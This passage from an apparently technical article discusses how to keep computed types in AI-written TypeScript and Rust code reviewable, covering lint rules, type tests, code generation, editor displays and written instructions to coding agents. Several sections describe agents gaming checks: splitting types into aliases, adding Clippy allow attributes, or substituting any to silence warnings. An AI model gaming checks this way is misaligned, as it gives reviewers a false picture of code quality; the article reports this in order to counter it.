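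The rule also needs information from the type checker. TypeScript 7.0, the current stable release, has no programming interface for other tools, so Microsoft advises projects that use typescript-eslint to install version 6.0 alongside it. Version 7.1, which adds a preview of such an interface, reached its release candidate on 4 December (Rosenwasser, 2026, *Announcing TypeScript 7.1 RC*).

### Limiting conditional and recursive types

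TypeScript's own depth limits protect the compiler, not the reader, and allow far more recursion than anyone can follow by hand. A team can set a stricter limit with ESLint, the general JavaScript linter that typescript-eslint extends. Its `no-restricted-syntax` rule forbids any pattern of code that the team describes. This setting forbids a conditional type inside another one:

```js
"no-restricted-syntax": ["error", {
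  selector: "TSConditionalType TSConditionalType",
  message: "Nested conditional type: can you list the results instead?"
}]
```

`DeepUnwrap` and `Paths` would both pass, because each contains only one conditional type and gets its complexity from recursion. To catch them, a team could write its own rule that reports any type whose definition refers to itself, or forbid conditional types altogether. ESLint can apply different rules to different folders, so the team could still allow these types in a shared library and forbid them in application pages. Mercury divides its Haskell code in a similar way.

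### Getting under a limit

Clippy's warning suggests moving parts of a complex type into separate definitions. This can help, but it also gives an agent an easy way to remove the warning without making the code more readable:

```rust
// score 300: warning
fn draw(items: Vec<Vec<Box<(u32, u32, u32, u32)>>>) { ... }

// score 10: no warning
type Inner = Box<(u32, u32, u32, u32)>;
type Middle = Vec<Inner>;
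type Outer = Vec<Middle>;
fn draw(items: Outer) { ... }

// score 100: no warning
struct Rectangle { left: u32, top: u32, width: u32, height: u32 }
fn draw(items: Vec<Vec<Box<Rectangle>>>) { ... }
```

The version with the lowest score is the hardest to read. A reviewer has to open three definitions to recover the original type, and still doesn't know what the four numbers mean. In the last version, the reviewer can see that the function draws rectangles. An agent can avoid the warning with just one type alias, which gives an existing type a new name, because the rule doesn't score aliases. In Rust's tests for the rule, an alias for the whole 300-point type carries the comment "no warning here".

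Programmers do the same with functions. In a 2024 discussion among Roc language developers (*Stream*), Brendan Hansknecht said that complexity rules tend to lead to quick fixes that put "arbitrary chunks of code into sub functions". Splitting a type may achieve just as little, as with the two halves of TanStack Form's `FieldMeta`.

A linter could make this harder by replacing every name with its definition before computing the score. `Outer` would then score 300 again. But the linter would also penalise good names, because a person has to judge whether `Rectangle` spares a reader from opening the definition.

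Agents can also switch the rule off. Rust's record of the expected warnings shows that Clippy's output may include the line that does this, `#[allow(clippy::type_complexity)]`, so an agent reading the output for a fix can find it there. Teams can add an automatic check that lists every new line of this kind in a pull request, so that reviewers at least know where to look.

### Plainer substitutes

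Giving each step of a computation a name is the mildest change, and the checker still catches the same mistakes. For example, a programmer can divide `Getters<Unwrap<Promise<Person>>>` in two:

```ts
type LoadedPerson = Unwrap<Promise<Person>>;  // result: Person
type PersonGetters = Getters<LoadedPerson>;
```

In an editor, a reviewer can hover over `LoadedPerson` to see the result of the first step. Naming the step adds a definition, which is worthwhile only if the reader learns something from the name.

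Another option is a union whose members each carry a tag, a property that identifies which alternative a value is. The function that returned a user or an order could return this type:

```ts
type Found =
  | { kind: "user"; name: string }
  | { kind: "order"; total: number };

function describe(found: Found): string {
  switch (found.kind) {
    case "user":  return found.name;
    case "order": return `Total: ${found.total}`;
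  }
}
```

Once the code has tested `kind`, the checker can determine which properties are available. If someone adds an invoice to `Found`, the checker reports that `describe` may now finish without returning a string, which shows the programmer where a change is needed. However, code that looks up a user still has to test the tag. Every value also needs the tag at runtime, so data from a server may have to be converted. If programmers always know whether they need a user or an order, separate `findUser` and `findOrder` functions are even simpler and don't need a union.

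A program can also generate plain types before the compiler runs. Scanferla recommends this in *Hyper-Typing*. He has seen other programmers condemn the extra build step, but says it has worked very well for him more than once. For the dotted paths, a short script could read a description of the account data and write out the union. If the project keeps the generated file with its other code, a pull request that renames `city` to `town` also shows the effect on the paths:

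```diff
 export type AccountPath =
   | "id"
   | "user"
   | "user.name"
   | "user.address"
-  | "user.address.city"
+  | "user.address.town";
```

With `Paths`, the reviewer would see only the renamed property. The generated list is as easy to read as a handwritten one, and nobody has to update it by hand. The script may be complicated, but programmers can run, test and step through it like any ordinary program.

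Generating types gives the team another script to maintain, and after the input changes, the types are out of date until someone runs it again. An automatic check can run the script on every pull request and reject the request if that changes the generated file. Generation also works only if the input is available in advance, so it can't replace a type like Scala's `BuildFrom`. Scanferla reports that he enjoys working with generated types, but doesn't say that he makes fewer mistakes with them.

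The remaining substitute is to check values while the program runs. Scanferla's essay begins with a function that tests whether an object has a property before printing it. He then makes the type stricter and removes the test. A team can also go the other way:

```ts
function printProperty(obj: Record<string, unknown>, key: string) {
  if (!Object.hasOwn(obj, key)) {
    throw new Error(`No such property: ${key}`);
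  }
  console.log(obj[key]);
}
```

`Record<string, unknown>` describes an object whose property names are text and whose values can be anything. The type checker now accepts the misspelt `printProperty(ada, "aeg")`, and the mistake appears only when that line runs. If no test runs it, a customer may be the first to see the error. But the runtime check also works when the property name comes from a user or a server, and TypeScript's types can't verify such names. Duncan's advice to save types for mistakes that silently corrupt data applies here too.

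### Tests for types

Some computed types have no good substitute. A programmer can make these easier to judge by adding tests, which state what result a type should give for a particular input. Two small helpers are enough for TypeScript:

```ts
type Equal<X, Y> =
  (<T>() => T extends X ? 1 : 2) extends
  (<T>() => T extends Y ? 1 : 2) ? true : false;

type Expect<T extends true> = T;

type Example = { id: number; user: { name: string } };

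type PathsTest = Expect<Equal<
  Paths<Example>,
  "id" | "user" | "user.name"
>>;
```

`Equal` gives `true` if its two inputs are the same type, and `Expect` accepts only `true`. If `Paths` gave any other result for `Example`, `tsc` would report an error. The test is a type, so it has no effect on the running program.

A reviewer can read the last five lines without opening `Paths`. Those lines show a small record and its three paths, and the type checker has confirmed that they match. The reviewer may notice that the list includes an unwanted "user". Even if the agent misunderstood the task in both the type and the test, the test shows the mistake in plain text.

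A test covers only the input it names, so the choice of inputs matters. Two more inputs reveal problems that `Example` doesn't:

```ts
const a: Paths<{ id: number; user?: { name: string } }> = "user.name";
// error: Type '"user.name"' is not assignable to type '"id" | "user"'.
```

const b: Paths<{ tags: string[] }> = "tags.push";
// no error
```

The first exposes the problem with optional properties described earlier. The second shows that `Paths` accepts "tags.push", because an array counts as an object and `push`, the method that adds an item, is one of its properties. A reviewer could easily miss this when reading the definition. It helps to ask an agent to include optional properties, arrays, unions and `never` among the inputs, since TypeScript's less obvious rules often involve them.

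These two examples use ordinary assignments, which produce clearer errors than `Expect`. When a test with `Expect` fails, the error message contains only the fact that `false` doesn't satisfy `true`. However, an assignment shows only that one value fits, not that the whole result is right. To test that a type rejects a value, a programmer can put the comment `@ts-expect-error` above the assignment, and the checker will report an error if the assignment passes.

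Tests can also catch changes caused by an upgrade. When TypeScript 7.0 changed how types split emoji, a test with an emoji in it would have failed, even though nobody had edited the type.

One drawback of the helpers is that `Equal` is itself an elaborate type. The typescript-eslint documentation calls a slightly longer version "arcane code" and recommends switching off the rule against unnecessary type parameters in files that test types, because the rule reports this code by mistake. But a project needs only one copy of `Equal`, and reviewers can rely on it for every test. The case for type tests rests on logic rather than a measured gain in review speed or accuracy. The review experiment proposed earlier could measure any gain by giving some reviewers the elaborate type with tests and others the same type without them.

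### What editors can display

An editor can show the result of a computed type without any change to the code. In TypeScript, expandable pop-ups let a reader expand a type and then any named types inside it. They were previewed in version 5.9 and are also part of 7.0, for which Microsoft rebuilt the editor support. When 7.0 was released in July, VS Code users needed a separate extension for it, but Microsoft planned to build in the support within weeks.

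Speed affects whether people use these features. Microsoft reports that engineers at Slack had found their editor almost unusable because TypeScript took so long to load, so they typically left type checking to the automated build. Version 7.0 loads the same code in a few seconds. At Canva, the wait for the first error in the editor fell from about 58 seconds to 4.8. A pop-up that takes a minute to appear doesn't help a reviewer much, though these figures measure only waiting time and not how well people understand the types.

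Programmers can also make a pop-up simpler with a small helper type:

```ts
type Show<T> = { [K in keyof T]: T[K] } & {};
```

`Show` copies every property unchanged. If a type combines two records, the editor's pop-up may show only their names, joined by `&`. Wrapping the type in `Show` usually makes the editor list all the properties together, though it expands only the outer layer. If an agent adds `Show` throughout a project, reviewers have another computed type to read. A reviewer can instead use `Show` in a temporary file and delete the file afterwards.

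The closest measurement is for Argus, which more than doubled the share of Rust trait faults that programmers located. That result supports better displays in general, but Argus shows why the compiler rejected a program, while these pop-ups show what a type is. Someone reviewing a pull request on an ordinary web page also can't see the pop-ups. They can still read tests for types, because the expected result is in the code.

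### Instructions to agents

Written instructions are the cheapest remedy. Goldberg (2026), in *Make AI Write Better Code*, a conference talk from November, recommends teaching agents a project's common tasks through skills, and supporting this with linting, type checking and tests. The talk's summary draws on Goldberg's experience in open source and at Sentry, gives no figures, and doesn't mention plain types. A team could add them with a few lines like these:

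```text
Use named records and unions unless a computed type catches a mistake
that they would miss. Name that mistake in the pull request.
Add a type test for every new conditional, mapped or recursive type.
Do not replace a computed type with any or a type assertion.
Do not split a type only to satisfy the linter.
```

The fourth line is there because `any` is also a simple type, so an agent told only to keep types simple could use it and give up type checking. Asking the agent to name a mistake that the type prevents gives the reviewer a claim to test. If the agent says that `Paths` prevents misspelt field names, the reviewer can ask whether a list of five paths would do the same.

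Agents don't always follow instructions, as the avoidable suppression comments in *AgenticTyper* showed. Examples in the instructions may also contradict the rules next to them, as they do in the Playbooks skill on advanced types, so a team should check that its sample code uses the kind of types it wants.

Some of these lines are easy to enforce automatically. A script can reject a new conditional type that has no test, and a linter can reject `any`. Checking whether a plain type would have caught the same mistake is harder to automate, but an agent can help by writing both the plain and the elaborate version. The reviewer can then run `tsc` on each with the same deliberate errors, such as a misspelt path or a renamed property, and keep the plain version if it catches them all.
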